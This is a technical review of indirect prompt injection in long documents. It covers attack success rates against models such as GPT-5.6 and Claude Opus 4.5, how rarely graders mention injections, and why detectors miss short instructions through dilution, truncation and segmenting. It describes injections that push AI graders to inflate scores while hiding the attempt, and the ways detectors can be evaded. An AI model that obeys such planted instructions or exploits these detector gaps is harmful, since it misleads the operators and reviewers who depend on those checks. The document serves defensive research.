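The Wharton study used simple injections not adapted to each model, so its reassuring results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 apply only to injections of that kind. The attack success rate for GPT-5.6, a later model, averaged 0.61 over the four tasks with LongPIBench's most effective hand-written style, compared with 0.08 without an injection. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of position on GPT-5.6, so it is unknown whether the model is more vulnerable to injections at one end of a document.

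Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The rate was as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some cases must be much harder than others. An average over many documents can hide such differences, and a model that seems unaffected by position on average may still be weak at one position in a particular document.

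### Why silence does not show that a model failed to notice

Wanjura and colleagues also recorded how often a grader mentioned the injection in its answer. The frontier models did so in 1.4% of the contaminated trials. The rate was 4.1% for injections in the middle and 0.1% for those at the beginning or end.

The models may have detected injections that they didn't mention. The researchers had asked for grades, so a model could recognise the injection, disregard it and grade the paper without comment. The long injection also included an instruction not to mention it. A model could follow that instruction and still refuse to give full marks. The models mentioned the long injection in 0.6% of trials and the short one in 2.3%.

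Models rarely mentioned the injection, whether they resisted it or complied with it. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in only 0.1% of trials, and its scores barely changed. GPT-4o mini never mentioned it, even though the injection raised its scores by nearly 20 points.

Guo and colleagues found much the same in agents. Their tool-use tests included failed injections that the agent had definitely read, which they sorted by the agent's response. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of these and explicitly refused 0.7%. In the remaining 18.0%, it tried to carry out the instruction but did not achieve the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% and refused 33.2%. When an agent ignores an instruction, its behaviour looks the same whether it recognised the instruction as hostile, considered it irrelevant to the task, or was little influenced by it.

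Researchers would have to ask a model directly to find out whether it can recognise an injection. For example, they could give it the paper again and ask whether any sentence tries to influence the grade. They would also need to ask this about papers without injections to see how often it wrongly reports one.

The higher rate in the middle is surprising because models generally use facts there less well than facts at the beginning or end. An instruction in the middle may look out of place because it interrupts an argument. The beginning and end of a paper often contain notices and acknowledgements, so an unrelated sentence may stand out less there. The study did not test this explanation. Almost all the mentions came from two configurations, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

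An operator who relied on such remarks would have missed about 96% of the injections in the middle and 99.9% of those at either end. For high-stakes grading, Wanjura and colleagues advise having another language model review the transcripts.

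## Why do detectors miss short instructions in long texts?

Acting models rarely mention the injections they come across, so operators often add a separate detector. Many detectors reduce a text of thousands of tokens to a single score. They can miss a short instruction because harmless text dilutes its signal, because the detector's context window ends before the instruction begins, or because the detector gives more weight to other parts of the text. Each problem needs a different fix, but most published error rates do not separate them.

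### Dilution

Because attention weights add up to 1, a token loses weight as the text around it grows. If its score exceeds all others by 5, its weight in a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+N-1}.$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, this token has as much weight as 148 ordinary ones. The table also gives the combined weight of a 30-token instruction in which every token has the same lead over the harmless text.

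| Tokens in the text | Weight on one token | Weight on a 30-token instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 82.1% |
| 12,000 | 1.2% | 27.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 4.3% |

To keep 12.9% of the attention among 100,000 tokens, the single token would need a score lead of 9.6 instead of 5. A network can learn larger leads, but training a detector on short texts does little to require them.

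Averaging dilutes the signal from a short instruction even without attention. Some detectors give each token a score, average the scores and flag the text if the result is above 0. Suppose each of 30 injected tokens scores 4 and every harmless token scores −0.5. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is (30 × 4 − 70 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.85, so the detector flags it. In a 12,000-token paper, the average is −0.489, so the detector doesn't flag it. With these scores, the detector misses the instruction in any text of 270 tokens or more.

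Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. A clean paper would average −0.5, so the instruction changes the average by just 0.011. Ordinary papers probably differ from each other by more than that. Even if the scores of harmless tokens vary independently, the instruction's effect on the average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the random variation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

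A detector that uses the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution, but it raises more false alarms as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a clean text triggers a false alarm 1.2% of the time at 12,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000.

### Probes for very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both problems at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that uses the hidden states of a model already processing the text, so it needs very little extra compute. These probes are meant to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks rather than injected instructions, but the difficulty is similar because a short harmful request can be surrounded by a huge amount of harmless code.

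The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts only and also set the thresholds on short prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they added whole code repositories to the requests, which brought the harmless prompts to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The results, in per cent, depended heavily on how a probe combined the tokens' scores:

| How the probe combines scores | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long |
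|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring token in each head | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The plain average missed almost every attack in the long prompts. An attention-weighted average can give suspicious tokens more weight, but it still missed 88% of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues say this probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results it raised none and missed most attacks, as dilution would predict. A probe that used only the highest-scoring token in each head caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

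The best compromise among the probes trained on short prompts was to slide a window of ten tokens along the text, compute an attention-weighted average inside it, and keep the highest result:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. All the weights share the same softmax denominator, which cancels out of the fraction, so text outside the window cannot dilute the average inside it. An alarm also requires a high average over ten tokens rather than one unusual token, which reduces false alarms.

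Training on long prompts worked about as well and needed no change to how the probe combined scores. An attention-weighted average can evidently work on long texts if the probe is trained on them. But the training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the hidden states of such long inputs did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

These results point to dilution more clearly than most, although the researchers did not report them by position. They put the harmful request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. Models usually make good use of text at the very start and end, so poor use of text in the middle is unlikely to explain a miss rate of 99%.

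Full language models can have the same difficulty when prompted to classify the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on long attacks, missing 6.1% of them compared with 8.6% of the short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks and only 11.4% of the short ones.

### Truncation

A detector with a smaller context window than the acting model may never receive the injected instruction. Both generations of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier have a 512-token window, according to their model cards, *Prompt-Guard-86M* and *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives the same figure. LongPIBench's default acting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a window 250 times as large. If the operator's software passes only the first 512 tokens of a 12,000-token paper to Prompt Guard, the classifier receives 4.3% of what the acting model receives. Meta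 recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and checking all of them.

Truncation can look like position bias. A classifier that receives only the first 512 tokens can flag an instruction there but not one that comes later, so its detection rate drops abruptly at the cut. If the software keeps the last 512 tokens instead, the classifier misses earlier instructions. Neither result shows whether the classifier detects instructions better at some positions than others within the text it receives.

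Truncation can show up in a detector's error rates. If the whole instruction lies beyond the point where the detector truncates the text, the detector receives the same input for a contaminated text as for its clean version, so it must flag both equally often. Its false positive rate then equals 1 minus its false negative rate. For example, if it wrongly flags 4% of clean papers, it would miss 96% of the contaminated ones.

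Truncation can remove the injected instruction even in experiments on short documents. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small classifiers, including two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, on emails and tables with an injected instruction at the end. The test software cut every input to 512 tokens. If it cut from the end, as such software usually does, the classifier never received the instruction in any document that filled the window.

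### Nine detectors on long documents

LongPIBench offers the broadest comparison of detectors on long documents. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on the benchmark's four tasks, and four gave the same verdict on every synthetic document. Besides the DeBERTa and DistilBERT detectors described earlier, these were one that uses embedding vectors, which flagged nothing, and a method called known-answer detection, which flagged everything. Attention Tracker, which inspects attention weights, fell between these extremes. The other four had the following false positive and false negative rates, in per cent:

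| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |
| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |
| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |

PIShield has the most useful results. It caught 87% of the injected instructions in code but only 15% of those in emails. Emails contain many genuine requests, which may make an injected one harder to tell apart. PIShield raised no false alarms on 400 clean documents, but with a sample that size, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 false alarms per 10,000 clean submissions.

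The detectors performed similarly on real documents. PIShield again had no false alarms but missed 18% to 74% of the injected instructions, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 46% to 100% of the clean documents.

#### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Dilution can explain missed instructions, but it can't explain why DataSentinel flagged nearly every clean paper and résumé. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains that known-answer detection gives a language model a test instruction together with the text. If the model fails to follow the test instruction, the method flags the text as containing a competing one. DataSentinel uses a model specially trained for this test. A long, harmless paper might also keep the model from following the test instruction, in which case its length would cause a false alarm.

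According to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), PIShield applies a linear classifier to the hidden state of the input's final token at one chosen layer. The classifier can therefore use only information that reaches that token through attention. The rest of a long document could dilute the signal from a short instruction, and the recency bias described earlier could make instructions near the end easier to detect.

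LongPIBench probably placed the instruction near the end of the text. Its default attack success rates for Llama match those for the end position in all four tasks, including 70% for emails and 87% for code. If the detector tests used the same placement, PIShield missed a third of the instructions in papers even though they were close to the token it examines.

Liu and colleagues do not say how they gave documents of many thousands of tokens to classifiers with a 512-token window, but the placement of the instruction allows a check for truncation. If the instruction came at the end, the first 512 tokens were the same in the clean and contaminated versions, so a detector that received only those tokens would flag both at the same rate. Prompt Guard flagged 38% of the contaminated papers and 4% of the clean ones, so it can't have received only the first 512 tokens every time. Truncation could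 still explain the email task, where Prompt Guard flagged 2% of the contaminated threads and 1% of the clean ones. The check doesn't work for detectors that gave the same verdict on everything, because their rates would be equal with or without truncation.

#### Thresholds

The tests measured each detector at one threshold, so they don't show whether the signal disappeared or the threshold was wrong for these texts. PIShield's lack of false alarms suggests it might catch more injections with a lower threshold, while Prompt Guard 2 may need a higher one. In Meta's own test, at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the larger Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks and the original Prompt Guard detected 21.2%. That test used direct attempts to override a model's safety rules, drawn from Meta's private data, and the result clearly does not carry over to the clean papers and emails in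 LongPIBench.

Changing the threshold will not always help. Biswas set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless standalone prompts would trigger an alarm, then used the same threshold for other kinds of text. Across the tests, the classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks. The average score of the missed attacks was nearly always below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the classifiers rated them as almost certainly harmless. To catch most of them, an operator would need a threshold close to 0, which might also flag many clean texts.

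Wang and colleagues found similar trade-offs on six datasets of long texts, with Qwen3-4B as the acting model. They measured how often injections succeeded with a detector in place, and how well the system did its normal task on clean texts. When the task was to summarise government reports, a direct injection succeeded 86% of the time both without a defence and with Prompt Guard. DataSentinel reduced this to 12%, but the quality score for clean reports fell from 0.31 to 0.07, presumably because DataSentinel blocked so many of them.

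However, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a general safety model that can apply written rules, cut the attack success rate to 23% with no loss of quality on clean reports. It also stopped every attack of a stronger style in this task. Some detectors can therefore still work on long documents. But these tests did not vary text length, and Wang and colleagues designed them to evaluate their own method, which did even better.

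### Does length itself cause the misses?

In LongPIBench's length test, attack success against MetaSecAlign 8B rose from 0.00 with an abstract to 0.78 with the full paper. This is some evidence that harmless text weakens defences, but the test measured whether the acting model followed the injected instruction, not how often a detector missed it.

One defence in the test does include a detector. DataSentinel decides whether the text contains an injection, then a second program, PromptLocate, tries to find and remove it. Attack success against this combination rose from 0.13 with an abstract to 0.19 with two more sections and 0.45 with the full paper. As with MetaSecAlign, the 0.45 figure equals a four-task average, and the rate for full papers alone was 0.56. DataSentinel had flagged every contaminated paper in the separate detection test, so the remaining attacks on full papers probably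 succeeded because PromptLocate failed to remove the right text, not because DataSentinel missed them.

The content of the surrounding text can also mislead a detector. Biswas compared instructions on their own with the same instructions inside harmless documents. Some used openly harmful wording, and others were harmless-sounding requests that changed the model's behaviour. The classifiers responded mainly to harmful wording. Putting an instruction in a harmless document either lowered its score or failed to raise it, even though these classifiers are supposed to find instructions hidden in documents.

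Such a classifier may thus miss a polite request for a high rating even in a short text. A defender can check this by testing the instruction alone, in a short document, and in a long one. If the detector misses it at every length, neither dilution nor truncation is the cause, and training on more examples of that kind of instruction is more likely to help than splitting the text.

### Position bias in the detector itself

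A detector can receive the whole text and still represent some parts better than others. The best evidence comes from embedding models, which share their basic design with many classifiers. In January 2026, Schuhmacher and colleagues compared these models' vectors for documents of three to six Wikipedia articles with the vectors for each article on its own. They found that the models represented the first article best and usually the second and third worst, with a slight recovery towards the end.

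The researchers tested two models that build the document's vector differently. One uses the hidden state of the start marker, and the other averages over all tokens. The averaging model also favoured the first article. Its average gives every token equal weight, but attention in earlier layers has already mixed the tokens' content. When the researchers averaged only the tokens of a single article within the document, the result stayed closest to the original article if that article came first. Averaging therefore dilutes a short passage and still doesn't treat all positions equally.

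Both are encoder models, so the causal mask cannot explain why they favour the start. In the model that uses the start marker, that marker attended most to the first block of text, but the attention pattern only partly matched the pattern of representation. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that changes at the start of a text affect its embedding more than identical changes in the middle or at the end. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that embedding search gets worse when the relevant content comes later.

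A detector built on such embeddings might therefore detect instructions best at the start of a text. But the researchers studied models trained for search, and training on injected instructions could teach a classifier to find them later in the text too. LongPIBench's results don't show whether this happens, because they don't break down detector errors by position and its embedding-based detector missed every instruction.

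Two other studies did vary the instruction's position. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) kept a detector's training data fixed and moved the instruction in the test texts. It reports four accuracy figures for each position, all between 96.9% and 99.9%. All four were lowest when the instruction was in the middle, but by no more than 0.45 percentage points.

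*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) tested an acting model trained to recognise and reject harmful instructions in documents. The model rejected 92.6% of those at the beginning, 91.2% in the middle and 93.4% at the end, so the largest gap was only 2.2 points. Unfamiliarity with the middle position can't explain why the rate was lowest there, because the training examples had their instructions in the middle.

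In both studies, instructions at the ends of the text were slightly easier to find than those in the middle. These differences are far smaller than the one for Google DeepMind's averaging probe, whose rate of missed attacks rose from 14% to 99% on very long prompts. However, neither comparison varied length and position together, and both methods worked well at every position. A detector that performs poorly on long documents could still have a much larger position bias.

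## What happens when a detector reads a text in pieces?

Splitting a long text into segments counters both dilution and truncation. A 40-token injected instruction makes up 0.4% of a 10,240-token paper but 7.8% of a 512-token segment, and every part of the paper reaches the detector. Usually, the detector scores each segment separately, and the software flags the whole text if any segment's score exceeds the threshold. However, splitting can cut an instruction in two, and each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

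### Cuts through an instruction

A passage of $m$ tokens has $m-1$ gaps between its tokens, and a cut at any of them divides it. If the segments have $s$ tokens each, and the passage is no longer than a segment and equally likely to start anywhere, the probability of a cut through it is

$$\frac{m-1}{s}.$$

When a detector reads a text in segments of 512 tokens, a 40-token instruction placed at random has a 39/512, or 7.6%, chance of being divided between two segments. The detector may still recognise a divided instruction, because one of the segments always contains at least 20 of its tokens, and in about half of the cases at least 30.

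Longer instructions are more likely to be split between pieces. LongPIBench's default injection for papers has about 130 words, or roughly 175 tokens, so a cut would fall inside it 34% of the time.

Overlapping segments solve this problem. If each segment repeats the last $o$ tokens of the one before, a new segment starts every $s-o$ tokens. Any passage of $m$ tokens then begins at most $s-o-1$ tokens after the start of some segment, and it fits into that segment if $(s-o-1)+m \le s$. An overlap of at least $m-1$ tokens therefore guarantees that some segment contains the whole passage. A 40-token instruction needs an overlap of 39 tokens, and an overlap of 64 covers passages of up to 65 tokens. The 175-token injection would need an overlap of 174. With an overlap of 64, in about a quarter of cases no segment would contain all of it.

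### Accumulating false alarms

If a detector wrongly flags a clean segment with probability $a$, and its errors on different segments are independent, it flags a clean text of $n$ segments with probability

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

A 10,240-token paper splits into 20 non-overlapping segments of 512 tokens. With a false positive rate of 1% per segment, the detector would flag 18.2% of clean papers. An overlap of 64 tokens raises the number of segments to 23 and the share of clean papers flagged to 20.6%. An overlap of 174 tokens raises them to 30 and 26.0%.

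Errors in different segments of a paper are only approximately independent. The segments share an author, a subject and a format, and overlapping segments share some tokens, so whatever misleads the detector in one segment probably recurs in others. The false alarms then fall on fewer papers. Suppose each clean paper has 20 segments, and one paper in ten has an error rate of 10% per segment while the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1%, but the detector flags only 8.8% of clean papers. At that average rate, the share of papers flagged can range from 1%, if the errors all fall on the same papers, to 20%, if no paper has more than one. The formula's 18.2% is close to the upper limit, so it is a cautious estimate.

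To flag only 1% of clean papers, a defender would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per segment, assuming errors are independent. Confirming that rate takes about 6,000 clean segments with no false alarms. It is simpler to run the whole procedure on complete clean documents and count how many it flags.

### The choice of segment size

The following figures apply to a 40-token instruction in a 10,240-token paper, with no overlap and independent errors of 1% per segment:

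| Segment size in tokens | Segments | Instruction's share of a segment | Chance of a cut through it | Clean papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80 | 31.3% | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| 512 | 20 | 7.8% | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| 2,048 | 5 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 10,240 | 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

Smaller segments dilute an injected instruction less, but they split more instructions across segments and cause more false alarms. A real detector's error rate per segment would also change with segment size, so only a test can show which effect dominates.

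Liu and colleagues tested detectors on LongPIBench using segments of different sizes. For most detectors, larger segments led to more missed injections and smaller ones to more false alarms. No segment size gave any detector a good balance between the two errors. They conclude that segmenting alone does not make existing detectors reliable on long documents.

The lower miss rate with small segments may be partly due to false alarms, because a contaminated document counts as detected even if the alarm comes from a harmless segment. In the example with 128-token segments, the 79 harmless ones would set off an alarm in 54.8% of contaminated papers even if the detector never recognised the injected instruction. Recording which segment triggered the alarm would identify these accidental detections. A fairer comparison would also adjust the threshold for each segment size so that the detector flags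 the same share of clean documents at every size.

### Instructions that depend on distant text

Overlap between segments only helps when an instruction occupies one continuous passage. Some instructions make sense only together with text several pages away, and no segment of ordinary size contains both parts. Whether a sentence is an injection can also depend on the document around it. A request for a high rating is normal in a shop's email to a customer and hostile in a paper under review, but a detector that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

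In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a detector performs when it judges pieces of a text separately. The paper describes the removal program from the previous section, which relies on the detector DataSentinel. In one test, DataSentinel rarely misjudged complete texts, but it missed 81% of the contaminated segments when it judged them one at a time. After the researchers added 1,000 segments to its training data, it still missed 63%. The segments were often sentence fragments, averaging about 11 words in a related test, so performance would probably drop much less with 512-token segments.

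They also tested an injection spread over three consecutive product reviews. Each of 30 products had these three reviews and seven clean ones, and every review served as one segment. The table gives the percentage of clean reviews wrongly flagged and of contaminated reviews missed:

| Method | Hand-written injection | Automatically optimised injection |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, each review alone | 60 / 69 | 19 / 82 |
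| DataSentinel trained on segments, each review alone | 44 / 32 | 68 / 64 |
| DataSentinel trained on segments, reviews in groups | 1 / 2 | 0 / 4 |

The group method joins the reviews in order and finds the shortest run, starting from the first review, that the detector flags. It marks the last review in that run as contaminated, removes it, and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. Between rounds, a small language model looks for further injected material that fits badly with the surrounding text. Each search halves the remaining range at every step, so a text of 24 segments needs about five checks per round.

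The rates for single reviews look inconsistent. If the clean reviews were the same for both injections, a detector that judges each review alone should have flagged those clean reviews about equally often, but the rates are 60% and 19%. The group method's advantage is large enough that it would remain even if these figures were somewhat wrong.

However, grouping dilutes the injection again, because the later it comes in a long paper, the more harmless text the detector receives with it. This may be one reason the combination of DataSentinel and PromptLocate works less well on long documents. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.00 against it on three earlier benchmarks with short texts, compared with 0.45 on their own benchmark.

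### Detection and removal in short documents

In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight detectors and then tested two ways of deleting what a detector finds. Their documents come from two public question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with 900 test samples from each. SQuAD's paragraphs are fluent, while TriviaQA's web text is rougher, with repeated titles and leftover page elements. The documents are closer in size to single segments than to long papers, so the results show how detectors handle pieces of that size.

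The researchers inserted instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the beginning, middle or end of a document. The instructions came in five styles, ranging from a plain request to a combination of several tricks.

#### Training data and detectors

Chen and colleagues trained three of the detectors themselves. Their main training set used 18,891 SQuAD documents, of which 40% were clean and the rest had an instruction at the head (15%), in the middle (30%) or at the tail (15%). The instructions came from a general collection of requests for language models, and all were in the plain style.

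The other five detectors were two general language models prompted to look for injections, and three ready-made ones: Llama Guard, a general safety model, Protect AI's injection detector, and Meta's Prompt Guard. The table shows the percentage of contaminated SQuAD documents that each detector flagged, averaged over the five styles, and the percentage of clean documents it wrongly flagged in each collection:

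| Detector | Head | Middle | Tail | Clean SQuAD | Clean TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 70.6 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 2.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, prompted | 36.0 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 0.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Protect AI | 30.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard | 88.8 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DeBERTa, trained on SQuAD | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
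| Qwen2-0.5B, trained on SQuAD | 95.9 | 96.9 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, trained on SQuAD | 97.4 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing detectors struggle with indirect injections and that specially trained ones do well. Prompt Guard is a partial exception to the first finding: it caught about 93% of the injections in SQuAD documents with no false alarms. It missed far more in LongPIBench, but the two benchmarks use different injections, so length may not explain the whole difference.

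The best position for detection depended on the detector. Prompt Guard detected instructions most reliably in the middle of a text, Protect AI's detector at the head, and Llama3-8B at the tail. Prompt Guard also did best in the middle of short TriviaQA documents, detecting 90% of instructions there, compared with 71% at the head and 73% at the tail.

The researchers also found that a detector trained with instructions in only one position worked well there and much worse elsewhere. Training on the middle alone carried over to other positions better than training on the head or tail alone. They recommend including all three positions in the training data.

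#### Over-flagging outside the training domain

The trained detectors flagged at most 0.22% of clean documents from the collection they were trained on. On the other collection, the rate depended on the model and the text. DeBERTa flagged 12.4% of clean TriviaQA documents after training on SQuAD but only 0.4% of clean SQuAD documents after training on TriviaQA. The corresponding rates were 27.3% and 18.9% for Qwen2-0.5B, and 11.1% and 6.1% for Qwen2-1.5B. Training on fewer contaminated documents reduced false alarms in most cases but reduced detection more.

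Splitting a text into segments would make this problem worse. A long paper contains reference lists, tables and formulas that may look nothing like a detector's training data. If a detector had an independent 12.4% chance of wrongly flagging each such segment, it would flag 93% of clean papers with 20 of them.

#### Removal by segment and by extraction

Removal by segment divides a flagged document into sentences, runs the detector on each, and joins the sentences it accepts. Removal by extraction uses a model trained to output the injected instruction. The software finds the longest stretch of text that the output shares with the document and deletes it. Chen and colleagues trained every removal model on SQuAD and tested it on TriviaQA. Averaged over the five styles, the percentage of instructions removed was as follows:

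| Method | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| By segment, DeBERTa | 89.8 | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| By segment, Qwen2-1.5B | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| By extraction, Qwen2-1.5B | 78.5 | 69.3 | 98.1 |
| By extraction, Llama3.2-3B | 67.5 | 70.2 | 90.2 |

Segment removal worked better overall than extraction. DeBERTa was the best detector of contaminated documents but was weaker than Qwen2-1.5B on single sentences, so a detector that does well on whole texts may not do well on pieces. Extraction with Qwen2-1.5B did much better at the tail than elsewhere, but even there it beat segment removal with the same model by only half a point. These removal rates may be somewhat too high, because the test counted an instruction as removed if it was no longer in the document, which could include cases where fragments remained.

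Chen and colleagues call the tail the most effective attack position, and their measurements support this for the models they tested. Without a defence, instructions at the tail succeeded most often in all 15 combinations of three acting models and five styles. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rates in per cent were:

| Defence | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 47.8 | 77.4 |
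| Detection, then removal by segment | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Detection, then removal by extraction | 9.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |

Extraction gave better protection at the tail, where the danger was greatest, but left the middle much more exposed. Most of the attacks that survived segment removal used a single style that was missing from the detector's training data, so better training data might close part of the gap.

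Neither method did much harm to clean documents. DeBERTa wrongly flagged about one clean TriviaQA document in eight, but the acting models' accuracy on the original questions changed by less than 0.3 points. In documents this short, a wrongly deleted sentence rarely contained the answer. Wrong deletions might do more harm to a review or summary of a long paper, which depends on many parts of the text.

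### Practical repairs

The simplest fix is to overlap the pieces by one token less than the length of the longest instruction the defender wants to keep whole. Any continuous instruction up to that length then appears whole in at least one piece. This takes more computation and adds some false alarms.

Cutting at natural boundaries also helps. Software can fill each segment with whole sentences up to the size limit and repeat the last few in the next segment. *PromptLocate* compared cutting at sentence boundaries with cutting where the meaning of neighbouring words changes abruptly, and scored how well the passage found matched the true injection, with 1 as a perfect match. When the injection followed the clean text, sentence cuts scored 0.96 and meaning-based cuts scored 0.97. When it was at a random place, possibly inside a sentence, the scores fell to 0.83 and 0.92. Sentence boundaries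 are therefore a reasonable default, but they don't always separate injected text from clean text.

When an input combines several sources, such as reviews, comments or emails, splitting it between sources keeps each author's words together. Jia and colleagues point out that this also helps an operator trace an injection to the person responsible. Long sources still need to be divided further, and detecting an injection spread over several sources also requires checking the combined text.

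A detector can get some context without reading the whole document. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares each sentence with the user's trusted instruction and with the other sentences, using a model that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. AgentWatcher instead uses attention weights to choose which windows of text to check.

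Training and thresholds should match the way the detector will be used. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the removal tests, trained a small detector on excerpts from pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection. In use, the detector reads overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the score of its highest-scoring window, with a threshold set on whole pages. On HTML pages, it wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages and missed about 2% of injections. When the same pages were converted to Markdown, a simpler text format, these rates rose to 7.4% and about 6%. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. This is good evidence that reading in windows can work. But the training and test pages came from the same collection, and other results on trained detectors suggest that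 false alarms would increase on unfamiliar material.

Finally, a slower model can check the flagged segments together with their surroundings. *WebSentinel* (2026) does this for web pages by giving a language model each suspicious segment it has extracted, along with the page stripped of scripts, styling and repeated elements. The model can then detect, for example, a pop-up whose text does not fit the page's purpose.

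Such a check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, and the slower model wrongly confirms 5% of those. The combined false alarm rate is 0.05% per segment, so the share of clean 20-segment papers flagged falls from 18.2% to about 1%. The slower model needs to run only on papers with an alarm. But it can't recover an instruction that the detector missed, and it will reject some correct alarms. If the detector catches 95% of injected instructions and the slower model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The detector's threshold should therefore be low enough to let few instructions through, leaving the slower model to remove the additional false alarms.

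## Can attention weights reveal injected instructions?

Cutting a text at fixed intervals takes no account of where an injected instruction is. Attention weights might show its location, because a model that follows an instruction usually attends to it. Attention Tracker raises an alarm when a model attends too little to its trusted instruction. PISanitizer deletes the passages that draw the most attention, and AgentWatcher uses attention to choose which parts of a document another model should check. All three need a model's attention weights, so an operator whose acting model is closed and commercial must also run an open model.

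### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared attention in Llama3-8B on inputs with and without an injected instruction in the data. It used the attention weights from the last input token, just before the model starts its answer. In some heads, the trusted instruction received much less weight when the data contained an injected one. The paper calls this the distraction effect and reports that it was stronger for styles of injection that succeeded more often.

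For head $h$ in layer $l$, the weight on the trusted instruction $I$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

Only some heads show the effect, so the method first has to find them. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, gave the model a trivial instruction to go with them, and made contaminated copies by adding a basic injection to the end of each sentence. A head counts as important if

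$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its weight on the instruction, $N$ stands for normal inputs, $A$ for attacked ones, and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction an average weight of 0.60 in clean inputs and 0.30 in contaminated ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side 0.46, so the head qualifies. If the second standard deviation were 0.05, the right side would be 0.50 and the head would drop out.

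To check a new input, the method averages the attention weight on the instruction across the important heads. It flags the input if this average, called the focus score, is below a threshold. The acting model computes the weights anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random contaminated input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On two benchmarks of mostly short texts, they report improvements of up to 10% over existing detectors.

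#### Errors on long documents

On LongPIBench's synthetic documents, Liu and colleagues measured the following error rates for Attention Tracker, in per cent:

| | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents flagged | 43 | 35 | 43 | 23 |
| Contaminated documents missed | 3 | 0 | 21 | 19 |

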